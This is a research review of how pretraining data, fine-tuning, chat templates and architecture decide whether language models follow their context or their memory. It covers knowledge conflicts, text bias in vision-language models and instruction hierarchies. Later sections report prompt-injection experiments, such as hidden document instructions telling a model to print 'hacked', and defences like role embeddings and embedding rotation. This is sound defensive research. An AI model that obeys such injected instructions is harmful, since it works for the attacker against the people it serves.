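In the next version, each document had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. A model can predict the first mention of a fact only from memory, but it can predict the second from either memory or the context. This model learned to use the context before it learned to recall facts. In conflicts it consistently followed the context, although it had memorized the true facts and gave the correct next token an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no biography.

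The researchers then replaced facts in the earlier paragraph with random ones 1 per cent of the time and left the later paragraph correct. The model again followed the context at first, but switched to memory as its recall improved. It switched sooner at error rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

Switching from copying to memory reduces the model's training error once it recalls nearly all of the facts. Copying from the earlier paragraph is right about 99 per cent of the time, so a model that recalls only 80 per cent of the facts does better by copying. Where the two paragraphs disagree, the later one is always correct, so the model predicts it better from memory. As in the earlier calculation with a million training examples, a small share of conflicts is enough to determine which source the model relies on.

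Disagreements can also teach a model to rely on the context. In the task used in *On the Importance of Gating* (2026), some labels in the context differ from the usual ones, and the label in the context is the right answer. Memorising works well if such changes are rare, but once they are common, a model has to read the context to be accurate. Real text presumably contains both kinds of disagreement. An encyclopaedia article may give a wrong date in its first paragraph and the right one further down. A news story may announce a company's new chief executive, and the rest of the story then agrees with the announcement rather than with older documents. The share of conflicting text in a dataset is therefore not enough to predict which source a model will learn to trust.

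### Losing and keeping the ability to use context

As the errors led the model to rely on memory, it got worse at answering questions about unfamiliar people, which it could answer only from the context. By the end of training with 1 per cent errors, it answered only 31.5 per cent of these questions correctly. Its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, had moved from the answer in the supplied paragraph to the person's name in the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that copy from the context deteriorated because the model rarely needed them during training.

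This makes the result on conflicts harder to interpret, because a model that follows memory may give the context little weight or may have become bad at reading it.

In these runs, every person appeared equally often. When the researchers made the frequencies Zipfian with α = 1, the model kept much more of its ability to use the context. The table gives its accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training:

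| Errors in the earlier paragraph | Equal frequencies | Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With 50,000 people and α = 1, the most frequently mentioned 5 per cent of people receive about 74 per cent of all mentions, and the rarest 5 per cent receive less than half of 1 per cent. The model has little chance to memorise facts about the rarest people, so it still benefits from using the context when they appear.

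A moderate skew worked best. With α = 0.5, the model's use of the context decayed again. With α = 2, one person would receive about 61 per cent of all mentions, and most people appeared too rarely for the model ever to learn to recall facts about people in general.

During training on Zipfian text with 1 per cent errors, the model switched from favouring the context to favouring its memory for the most common 5 per cent of people. For the rarest 5 per cent, it favoured the context throughout, sometimes even when it could recall the true fact. How often a model follows the context overall can therefore depend on whether researchers test common or rare facts.

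Skewed frequencies didn't produce this pattern without errors in the text. A model trained on error-free text followed its memory in 19.5 per cent of conflicts about common people and the context in 69.5 per cent. A model trained on text with 1 per cent errors followed its memory in 97 per cent and the context in 1.75 per cent. This second model could still use the context for most unfamiliar people, so an inability to read it explains little of the difference. This is good evidence that pretraining data can change how much weight a model gives each source, as well as what it knows.

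Kim and colleagues don't mention repeating these runs with other random seeds. The size of the gap doesn't rule out chance, since changing only the seed produced gaps as large in the grammar experiments. The model's switch to memory at all three error rates is more persuasive.

### Pythia and Olmo during training

Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in models trained on real text. They tested saved checkpoints of Pythia and of Olmo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, on countries and their capitals. To create conflicts, they gave the models a wrong capital for a real country. To test how well the models used the context alone, they invented 100 countries and their capitals.

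Both models learned to use the context before they could recall many capitals. In conflicts, they favoured the context early in training and moved towards memory later. Pythia's largest tested model, with 6.9 billion parameters, finished pretraining by following memory in 87 per cent of conflicts and the context in 5 per cent. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 55 and 39 per cent. Unlike the model trained on equally frequent people, Pythia remained good at using the context for countries it had never seen. (Instruction tuning later reversed the preference in both models.)

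The Pythia models went through the same sequence at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but the larger ones ended up relying more on memory. Their training data were the same, so data alone can't explain the difference between sizes. The larger models may have known more of the capitals, as Kim and colleagues suggest. How much a model can learn also mattered for their small transformer. When they increased the number of invented people from 50,000 to 100,000 or 200,000, it never learned to recall well and relied on the context. They attribute this to limited capacity, but if the number of training steps stayed the same, each person also appeared less often.

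*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that larger networks leaned towards memorising when trained on the same data as smaller ones. The larger networks needed more varied data before they learned to use the context well. All of these networks were tiny, and the task was to label synthetic items.

The trend across Pythia sizes also depends on the prompt. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test, the 6.9-billion-parameter model answered from memory in only 34 per cent of conflicts about capitals, less often than the 2.8-billion-parameter model did. Their prompt encourages copying because it repeats the false sentence without its last word, whereas Kim and colleagues asked a question and searched the model's longer answer. A model pretrained on the same data thus favoured memory with one prompt but not with the other.

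### From small models to large ones

The biography experiments altered one property at a time, so they show what caused the change in those models. The checkpoints show only that real models change in a similar order. Nobody removed the errors from Pythia's training data to see whether the switch to memory would disappear.

The model trained on biographies without errors knew the facts almost perfectly and still followed the context, which suggests that models don't switch to memory simply because they know more as training goes on. But Singh and colleagues saw networks move from context to memory without any errors in the training data, after much longer training. Kim and colleagues also used regularisation, which may have helped to preserve the use of context. Errors may therefore be unnecessary for the switch and only make it happen sooner.

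The opposite treatment of common and rare facts has better support in large models. Jeripity Venkata tested released assistants in conflicts that explicitly involved both their own knowledge and a document's claim. The odds of following the document fell by 31 to 40 per cent with each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity. The Llama model followed the document 85 per cent of the time for the facts it was least likely to know well and 54 per cent for those it was most likely to. All five models showed the trend, although popularity is only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, and popular facts may differ in other ways.

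The exact error rate is much less likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues' errors were random, so the same false fact rarely appeared twice. On the web, many pages repeat the same myth, and a model can memorise it. Real documents also contain clues to their reliability, such as a careless style, which could teach a model to distrust certain documents rather than context in general. Finally, a 1 per cent error rate favours memory only for facts that a model recalls more than 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all the facts in the small experiment met that threshold, but probably only a small minority do in a real model.

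If the findings do carry over, routine data cleaning could make sibling models disagree. Developers commonly remove repeated text, filter out unreliable pages and balance topics. Kim and colleagues warn that doing this too aggressively could remove the repetition, errors and skew from which their model learned to use both sources. Differences in cleaning could plausibly explain some differences between released models, but testing this would require pretraining larger models on real text with different amounts of cleaning, ideally with several seeds each.

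### Does too much text cause text bias?

Deng and colleagues make the main proposal about the role of training data in conflicts between images and text. They suggest that text bias "may stem from" an excess of text-only examples.

Their theorem limits the expected error on picture examples. With N text-only examples and M with pictures, and under certain assumptions, this error is very likely to be no more than roughly

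E + D × N/(N + M) + a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows

E is the lowest error that any setting of the weights could achieve on picture examples. D is the largest gap, across all settings of the weights, between a model's errors on the two kinds of example. When N is much larger than M, the middle term is large. From this, Deng and colleagues infer that models make more errors on picture examples and may therefore favour text.

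The last step doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares two kinds of example. In a conflict, the picture and the false text are both part of the same picture example, and a model could make errors on such examples by relying too much on either source. The theorem also treats training as a single search over both kinds of data, whereas most vision-language models start from a finished language model and are trained on pictures only later.

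The mixture could still matter in another way, as the earlier model with two cues illustrates. Suppose a share p of the examples has only text, a share q only a picture and a share r both, and every source is always correct. Training then minimises

p(w_text − 1)² + q(w_picture − 1)² + r(w_text + w_picture − 1)²

If the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the best weights are about 0.94 for text and 0.53 for the picture, so the text wins every conflict. If the first two shares are swapped, the picture wins. In this model, the source that more often supplies the answer alone gets more weight. But a real network can detect whether a picture is present and could learn separate rules for each case, so the calculation shows only that an imbalance could cause text bias.

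No published experiment seems to have varied the mixture of text and images in pretraining and then measured how the models settled conflicts between sources. Deng and colleagues varied the share of text-only data, but only while fine-tuning a finished model on 1,000 examples. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) varies the ratio of images to text in pretraining, and notes that the effects of mixing the two had not been documented thoroughly. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes models trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus another 520 billion of material such as video or captioned images. It reports that adding visual data had little effect on performance with text, but that doesn't show which source the models would follow in a conflict.

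The order in which a model learns from different kinds of data may matter, as well as the amount of each. Huang and colleagues first trained a small transformer on one kind of synthetic input, then added a second kind through a projector, much as developers add image input to a language model. The model depended more on the first kind. Blanking out the second reduced its accuracy from 97 to 34 per cent, while blanking out the first reduced it to 6 per cent.

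When Huang and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of input from the start, the variety of the second input affected learning more than the variety of the first. They attribute this to the order of the sequence, in which the second input came immediately before the label. A language model's earlier training on text could therefore make text dominant even if later training contained as many pictures as texts. But Huang and colleagues never made the two inputs disagree, so they measured which input the network depended on, not which it would follow in a conflict.

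Studies of released models offer only indirect evidence. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on filling a gap in a sentence about a picture, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". Without the picture, a model might expect "volleyball", but the picture shows women playing soccer. The more strongly a model favoured its text-only guess over the right word, the less likely it was to answer correctly with the picture. Expectations learned from text evidently matter, but the study didn't vary the training data, so its results can't show whether a different mixture would have weakened those expectations.

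*When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause. Pictures and recordings usually take up many more tokens than the accompanying text, and much of their content is redundant, so each token receives little attention. Wu and colleagues repeated a recording's tokens ten times, which added no information. In the last layers of Qwen2-Audio, the attention to an average text token rose from 1.2 to 8.7 times the attention to an average audio token. Training data can't explain that change, because the model's weights stayed the same. But paying more attention to a source isn't the same as favoring it in a conflict, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of task setup from those of the pretraining data.

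To test the data-imbalance explanation directly, researchers could train several small vision-language models on the same total amount of data, with different shares of text-only examples. Some models would train on pictures from the start, and others only after learning language. Researchers would check how well each model could use the picture alone and the text alone, then test all the models on the same conflicts between the two. If text bias rose with the share of text-only data in both groups, the result would support Deng and colleagues' explanation. If text bias depended mainly on when the pictures were introduced, the order of training would be the better explanation.

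## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can tune several copies of one base model on slightly different data and compare them. The copies share the same pretraining data and seed, which researchers often can't be sure of when they compare released models. Experiments with these controls have made the same base model rely more on its context after tuning on one dataset and more on its memory after tuning on another.

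### A rise and then a fall

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on its context at first, but that this reliance later falls. One might expect the initial rise, because many instructions come with a document to summarise or a table to read. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets (Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models on conflicts every 50 training steps. When Llama 2 trained on Tulu, its rate of following the context rose from 30 to 60 per cent and then fell to about 35. The other models and datasets produced the same pattern.

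Some of the conflicting passages were biographies of real people with details swapped. Others described invented events, such as an earthquake that made Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat. In a third test, the model was told to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". Explicitly asking the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the fall.

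Goyal and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the decline in context-following. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it, because context-following peaked well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, and scores on standard tests kept improving afterwards. The researchers also checked whether the tuning data had taught the model the facts that the tests contradicted. They removed every example that named a country or its capital (about 5 per cent of Alpaca), and context-following still fell on conflicts about capitals.

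A shortage of training examples with context didn't cause the fall in reliance on context either. Only about 30 per cent of Alpaca's examples include context, but the fall remained after training on those alone. It also appeared with SQuAD, a reading dataset in which the passage contains every answer word for word.

### Examples that need the context

The proposed explanation is that a model may not need a passage even when it contains the answer. For example, a model given a summary of Lionel Messi's career can still answer from memory which country he plays for. But if it is given a table of scores and asked which players scored most, it has to read the table.

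These two kinds of example have most influence at different times. In standard training, an example pushes up the score of the right answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset has 600 examples that need the context and 400 that memory can answer. At the start, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on the first kind and 0.8 on the second. The context examples then have a total push of 600 × 0.9 = 540 and the memory examples 400 × 0.2 = 80, so training at first mostly teaches the model to use the context.

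Later, the probabilities might be 0.98 for the context examples and 0.9 for the memory examples. The total pushes are now 12 and 40, so the memory examples dominate. Memory predicts the answers to those examples better than the context does, so the model can reduce its remaining error by relying on memory again. Examples with no context add to the push towards memory, because they reward recall from the start. Examples that used to need the context also start to reward recall once the model has memorised their answers.

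To test the explanation, the researchers measured how well the model could predict each response with the context removed, and discarded the 25 per cent of examples that were easiest to predict. After tuning on this version of Alpaca, context following barely fell from its peak. After tuning on SQuAD filtered in the same way, it didn't fall at all. The smaller amount of data probably isn't the reason, because context following still fell with the context-only version of Alpaca, which was much smaller than the original.

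This experiment is stronger evidence than the accompanying theorem, which concerns a one-layer transformer with some weights frozen. The theorem shows that, at a suitable learning rate, the first training step moves attention towards the context and the next moves it back, whereas the decline in real models took hundreds of steps.

Adding examples in which the context contradicts well-known facts helped only narrowly. Goyal and colleagues added a set of such examples 10 per cent the size of Alpaca. The tuned model more often followed altered biographies, which closely resemble the added examples, but it did no better on altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76 to 62 per cent.

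### Does instruction tuning favour context or memory?

Kim and colleagues found a much larger shift, towards the context. They tested Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B on conflicts about capitals before and after fine-tuning on Tulu. The rate of following memory fell from 86.8 to 18.3 per cent in Pythia and from 55.1 to 21.4 per cent in Olmo. The rate of following the context rose from 5.3 to 77.7 per cent in Pythia and from 38.9 to 71.6 per cent in Olmo.

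Comparisons of released models add to the disagreement:

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared | Effect of tuning on following the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, Olmo-7B | Before and after Tulu | Large rise |
| Goyal and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B | Checkpoints throughout tuning | Rise, then fall |
| Pandere and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | Released base and tuned models | Large fall for terse claims, much smaller for coherent ones |
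| Fouilhé and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B Instruct | Released base and tuned models | Fall |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Released base and tuned models | Rise for terse claims |

The stopping point could account for part of this. Kim and colleagues tested only the start and end of tuning. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 started at 30 per cent, peaked at 60 and finished at about 35, so a researcher who tested only the start and end would have reported a small rise and missed the peak. Both teams also studied Pythia-6.9B tuned on Tulu, and their results can both be right. Goyal and colleagues didn't set out to reconcile conflicting studies, but their curves imply that the apparent effect of tuning within one training run depends on which checkpoints are compared.

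It is less clear whether the stopping point explains why some released models follow terse claims less often than their base models do. That would require the rate at which they follow such claims to fall below its starting level, and Llama 2's did not. Nobody seems to have tested these models at intermediate points during tuning.

The fine-tuning data could also differ. Controlled experiments show that changing the data can reverse how a model settles conflicts between sources, but not that it did so for these models. The developers haven't published all the data they used, so outsiders can't repeat the fine-tuning with one part of the data changed.

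Researchers have tested the wording of the conflict on finished models, where it changes the size of the effect considerably. Wording also changes how often a model follows memory before tuning. Pythia-6.9B's base model did so far more often with Kim and colleagues' question than with Fouilhé and colleagues' repeated sentence, so tuning had much more room to lower the rate with the question. No study has given all of these prompts to the same series of checkpoints, although doing so would take little compute and could show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves.

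The chat format is another possible cause. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to find it. Most of the tuned models did worse than their base models when the prompt had the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns. Without the markers, their errors fell sharply and some did better than their base models, so the tuned models could still find the sentence.

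Testing an assistant on raw text, without chat markers, might make it look more attentive to its context than it is in use. But this can't easily explain the results for terse claims, because Pandere et al. and Fouilhé et al. both left out the markers, and several of their tuned models still followed the context less often than the base models did.

### The same questions with different documents

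In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide the clearest evidence that tuning data can lead sibling models to settle conflicts in opposite ways. They tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology, each with eight one-sentence documents. In one version of the data, the documents supported the right answer. In another, the questions and answers were the same but the documents came from an unrelated subject, so a question about law might come with eight sentences about health.

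The researchers then tested the models on new questions with documents that pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model still answered correctly:

| Qwen3 size | Before tuning | Tuned with irrelevant documents | Tuned with relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15.3 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 25.0 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 34.6 | 39.0 | 22.3 |
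| 8 billion | 37.3 | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 36.9 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

At all five sizes, models tuned with irrelevant documents became better at resisting misleading ones, while models tuned with relevant documents became worse. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the decline appeared when only four of the eight training documents were relevant.

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often a model chose the wrong answer that the documents supported. Some of the decline also comes from weaker knowledge. With no documents, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly after tuning with irrelevant documents and 58.4 per cent after tuning with relevant ones. That 6.3-point gap is less than half of the 14.5-point gap with misleading documents, so the tuning probably changed how much the model relied on documents as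 well as what it knew.

The unfamiliar prompt format doesn't explain the weaker knowledge of the models tuned with relevant documents. When the researchers gave these models eight irrelevant documents at test time, to restore the prompt's usual length and layout, the models' accuracy hardly changed.

These results may still be compatible with Goyal and colleagues' account, in which training examples push a model back towards memory when the documents repeat what it already knows. Many of the training examples were of this kind for the 14-billion-parameter model, which could answer 63.5 per cent of the questions before tuning. But Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the models only before and after tuning, so the tendency to follow documents may have peaked and then declined during tuning while still ending higher than it began.

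Training with more relevant context doesn't always make a model more dependent on it. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch on simple rules, with worked examples in the prompt. When the rule was an operation on binary digits or letters, such as reversing a string, models trained with more examples were more easily misled by wrong ones. For digit-by-digit arithmetic and a simple cipher, the number of examples made little difference. The researchers suggest that models learn to depend on context when using it is easier than learning the rule.

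### Tuning with and without passages

Another approach is to remove the passages altogether. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned two copies of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. One copy also saw relevant passages. The researchers then gave both copies questions with passages that contained false answers, and measured how often each copy gave the passage's answer:

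| Base model | Tuned without passages | Tuned with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Tuning with passages had almost no effect on general language tests, where the two Llama 3.1 copies averaged 68.4 and 68.2 per cent, but it made the models worse at answering factual questions without a passage. To find out why, Lee and colleagues tuned some models on false facts. Those that saw the false facts without passages memorised them more thoroughly and forgot more of the original facts. Models apparently memorise an answer less when a passage supplies it during tuning.

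The researchers also kept the number of examples fixed and raised the share with passages from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25. As the share rose, the models generally became better at using passages and slightly worse without them. A share of 50 per cent gave the best balance. Using one model for questions with a passage and another for questions without did slightly better, averaging 56.7 per cent against 55.6 for the best mixed model.

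When developers fine-tune a model on passages and responses, they can train it to predict both or only the responses. This choice mattered more than whether the data included passages at all. Llama 3.1 gave the false passage's answer 72.1 per cent of the time when trained to predict only the response, and 33.6 per cent when also trained to predict the passages in its instructions. A copy fine-tuned without passages gave that answer 60.7 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict a passage stores its content in the weights. Two developers could therefore use the same base model and the same text and still produce siblings that treat their context very differently.

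### Errors and public datasets

In the experiments with passages, the context was meant to help the model give the right response, whereas Kim and colleagues varied how reliable the context was. Their small transformers had been pretrained for 16,000 steps on text about 50,000 invented people, and they fine-tuned them for 500 steps on biographies of only 1,000 people. A model that had learned to follow memory because of errors in its pretraining text did so less after fine-tuning on error-free text. When a model pretrained without errors was fine-tuned on text that contained them, it increasingly followed memory for the facts it knew best, and more so as the error rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

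Brief fine-tuning can undo some of what a model learned in pretraining about which source to trust, at least in a very small network. Kim and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately. A developer whose model will read unreliable web pages could add errors to the context in the tuning data, while a developer whose model will search a carefully checked legal database could keep the context clean.

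Public instruction datasets also differ in how much they require a model to use the user's text. Wang and colleagues estimated this from a small tuned model's attention to that text while it processed each response. Using their main threshold, they classified 10 per cent of the instructions in ShareGPT as dependent on the user's text, compared with 18 per cent in UltraChat and 23 per cent in WizardLM.

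The choice of dataset strongly affected Llama 2 7B. It recovered 98.5 per cent of the key words from the hidden sentence after tuning on UltraChat, but only 33.8 per cent after tuning on ShareGPT, with texts of up to the same length. After tuning on WizardLM, it recovered 73.8 per cent, although that test used shorter texts. WizardLM had the largest share of instructions that depended on the user's text, yet it scored lower than UltraChat, so that share isn't the only thing that matters.

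This experiment tested reading comprehension and included no conflict between sources. But a model that misses most of a sentence in its context can hardly follow it, so siblings tuned on these datasets could appear to give their context different weight when they mainly differ in how well they read it.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a special token to the fine-tuning instructions that depended on the user's text. The token could then serve as a signal for the tuned model to attend closely to that text. With the token in the prompt, the ShareGPT model's recovery rate rose from 33.8 to 70.1 per cent, but its average rating on a general chat test fell from 6.5 to 5.7.

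### Tuning with pictures

Visual instruction tuning trains a model on pictures paired with instructions and good responses. The model can improve by learning to use the picture, or by learning what responses to such instructions usually look like. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured both in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For an instruction x, a picture v and a response y, they calculated two gains:

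R = log P_after(y | x, v) − log P_before(y | x, v)

B = log P_after(y | x) − log P_before(y | x)

R is the gain when the model sees the picture, and B is the gain when it doesn't. During visual instruction tuning, R and B rose at almost the same rate. During preference training, B rose more than R for the preferred responses. Chen and Li conclude that text drives the improvement and that this is why such models neglect pictures.

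The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The picture's contribution is the response's log-probability with the picture minus its log-probability without it, and R − B is how much training changes that contribution. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −20 with the picture and −30 without it, so the picture contributes 10. If visual instruction tuning raises both by 8, they become −12 and −22, and the picture still contributes 10. If preference training then adds 5 with the picture and 7 without it, they become −7 and −15, and the picture contributes only 8. So visual instruction tuning seems to have left the picture's contribution roughly unchanged, while preference training reduced it for the preferred responses. Some gain without the picture is unavoidable, because tuning also teaches a model the usual length and style of a response.

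Chen and Li also tried penalising the text-only gain. This raised scores slightly on most general benchmarks in instruction tuning, and in preference training it cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 27 per cent on one benchmark. Hallucination tests measure whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture. A false caption is a different problem because it is in the prompt, so a model that relies less on its learned expectations might still rely on the caption.

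Text-only tuning can also affect how a model uses pictures. Lee and colleagues turned their tuned language models into vision-language models, using the same image encoder and picture data each time. The models that had learned from passages generally described pictures more accurately. With Llama 3.1, for example, the overall score on the AMBER hallucination benchmark rose from 78.7 to 81.6.

Some measures improved, but the share of descriptions containing a hallucination rose from 39.8 to 47.2 per cent with Llama 3.1 and from 34.4 to 40.2 per cent with Qwen2.5. Still, two vision-language models with identical image training can evidently differ because their language models were previously trained on different text.

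Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow whichever source the prompt names, instead of always preferring one. Dassen and colleagues, whose tests found that naming the picture in the prompt barely changed what Gemma-3-4B did, trained a model this way. If the prompt names the picture in half of the training conflicts and the caption in the other half, a model that always follows one source is wrong half the time, so it has to use the request to choose the right answer. This training doesn't necessarily determine what the model does when the prompt names neither source, so two siblings could both follow the request and still have opposite defaults.

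### Training on ranked instructions

Developers often deliberately train models on which instructions to prioritize when they conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described an influential OpenAI method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. For compatible instructions, they split one request into parts, such as writing a poem and writing it in Spanish, and placed the parts in messages of different rank. The model learned to give the response that the whole request called for. For conflicting instructions, it learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. This training made GPT-3.5 much harder to attack, even with types of attack that the training data didn't include.

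A model can pass such tests without learning what a system message is. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled fine-tuning experiments and found that the tuned models often relied on two shortcuts, using the type of task to guess which text was the system's and giving priority to text near the start of the prompt.

If the system message comes first in every training example, the data has the earlier problem of two cues that always agree. A model can learn to obey the system message or to obey whatever comes first, and both rules fit the data perfectly. They give different results only when something else comes first, such as a long introduction that a developer puts before the instruction that matters. Adding varied examples to the training data helped but tended to fix one shortcut at a time. The researchers had more success changing the position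 numbers that mark each token's place, which gave the model a more consistent signal of where the system's text ended and the user's began.

The System Authority Delta can detect the position shortcut in finished models, because a model that obeyed whatever came first would have a delta of zero, even if it looked obedient in an ordinary test. The smallest Gemma 4 model has a delta close to zero, so it shows no sign of having learned anything about the system message beyond its position. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell whether Google trained it on fewer ranked instructions or whether it learned less from the same ones.

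## What architecture contributes and where in the network the choice is made

A standard language model gets very little information about who wrote each part of its input. It converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "ignore" gets the same embedding whether a developer, a user or a web page supplied it. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and the model has to infer anything else about the source. Two models could therefore learn different trust orderings from the same examples if one architecture made the source of each token easier to detect.

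### Marking the source of every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, tested this by adding a second list of numbers to each token's embedding. The list depends on whether the token belongs to the system message, the user message, outside data or the model's own output, and the model learns its values during fine-tuning. The researchers tuned Llama 2 13B with and without these role embeddings on the same data. They then hid instructions in documents telling the model to print the word "hacked". The table shows the percentage of attacks that each version resisted:

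| Tuning data | Position of the hidden text | Sources marked by ordinary text | Sources marked by special tokens | Role embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the document | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary | Both ends | 47.1 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| With attacks added | End of the document | 92.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| With attacks added | Both ends | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

Role embeddings helped in every row, but changing the data helped more. In the first row, the embeddings raised resistance by about 16 points. Adding examples of attacks to the tuning data raised it by more than 40 points with no change to the architecture.

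In a separate test of Llama 3 8B, the researchers also put attacks in the user's message, which is closer to a conflict between system and user. Role embeddings raised resistance to attacks in documents and user messages by 5 to 25 points, depending on the tuning data.

A broader comparison casts doubt on these gains. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tuned three versions of each of six models on the same 51,800 examples: a standard version, one with role embeddings, and one that rotates the embeddings of data tokens. The rotation splits an embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). It adds no trainable parameters, but it gives every word one embedding as an instruction and another as data.

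Rotation raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12 to 44 points over the standard version. A model scores high if it carries out an unrelated instruction placed among its instructions but not the same one placed in the data. On one set of attacks through documents, rotation cut the average success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. Role embeddings did not consistently improve the separation score, and their average attack success rates were within two points of the standard version's.

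The standard version in this comparison had special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was which, so role embeddings may have had little to add. Zverev and colleagues also tested more models, so their result is the better guide to role embeddings in general. The rotation result still shows that architecture can matter when the training data stay the same, at least for instructions hidden in documents.

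### The chat format

The chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single text that a model reads, also affects what a model can learn about its sources. Gemma 3's template puts the developer's text inside the user's turn, so however much Google trained the model to respect developers, there would be no separate system turn to mark their text.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the weights and the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how the instruction reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models from three families, running the Qwen models with and without reasoning. Their conflicts were mostly about small software tasks, such as where to write a file. The table gives the range within each family, leaving out replies that followed neither instruction:

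| Family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Developer's line wins, sent first in the system or developer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

In every model, the first line had a large advantage when both lines were in one message and a much smaller one, or none, when they were in separate messages. The last column, in which gpt-oss seems to follow the developer's line and Qwen doesn't, leaves out the many replies in which gpt-oss took no action. Counting those replies, the developer's line won only 35 per cent of the time in gpt-oss-20b and 51 per cent in gpt-oss-120b. The families also differ in training, chat format and serving software, so Laddha and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to any one of these.

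The first two columns affect how we should read Balp-Straffon and colleagues' System Authority Delta. The delta compares an instruction in the system message with the same instruction placed first in the user message. Putting it in the system message changes its role, but also separates it from the opposing instruction. In Laddha and colleagues' models, the first line lost 20 to 61 points when the two lines were separated, even though both stayed in user messages. They didn't test a Llama model, but a loss of that size could account for all of Llama-3.1-8B's delta of −0.29. The negative delta is therefore weak evidence that this model gives system messages less authority than user messages. With gpt-oss-20b, the first line lost 23 points from separation and the delta was still +0.20, so the developer role may strengthen an instruction more than that delta suggests.

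Laddha and colleagues also put the developer's instruction in a user message, labeled as the operator's policy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, this worked better than the real system message in every model, by 6 to 49 points. The likely reason is that all three chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer turn, so a policy placed there sits beside them, whereas a policy in a user message comes after them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the system message did not do worse in any model. Its weaker effect in the tool and file tasks might therefore come from what else the template puts in that turn, rather than from models giving system messages less weight.

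Templates also restrict which tests are possible. Qwen 3's template accepts a system message at the end of a conversation, and moving the developer's line there raised that line's win rate by 20 to 48 points. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that doesn't come first, so the same experiment can't compare the two generations.

### Different keys for pictures and words

For images, the main architectural explanation concerns attention. The token being processed has a vector called a query, and every earlier token has a vector called a key. The score between them is

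score = (query · key) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. An earlier token receives attention in proportion to e^score, so tokens whose keys match the query well get most of it.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *MaLoRA* that image and text tokens have very different keys. They measured the difference with a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 0.94 between image keys and text keys, compared with 0.01 between two sets of image keys and 0.02 between two sets of text keys. The language model's queries developed mostly during training on text, so Zheng and colleagues argue that the queries match text keys better and that this makes the model favour text.

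This is plausible for individual tokens, but an advantage per token doesn't guarantee that the text wins a conflict, because a picture has many tokens. If each text token's attention score is 1 higher than each image token's, each text token gets e (about 2.7) times as much attention. With 50 text tokens and 500 image tokens, the text then gets only 21 per cent of the attention.

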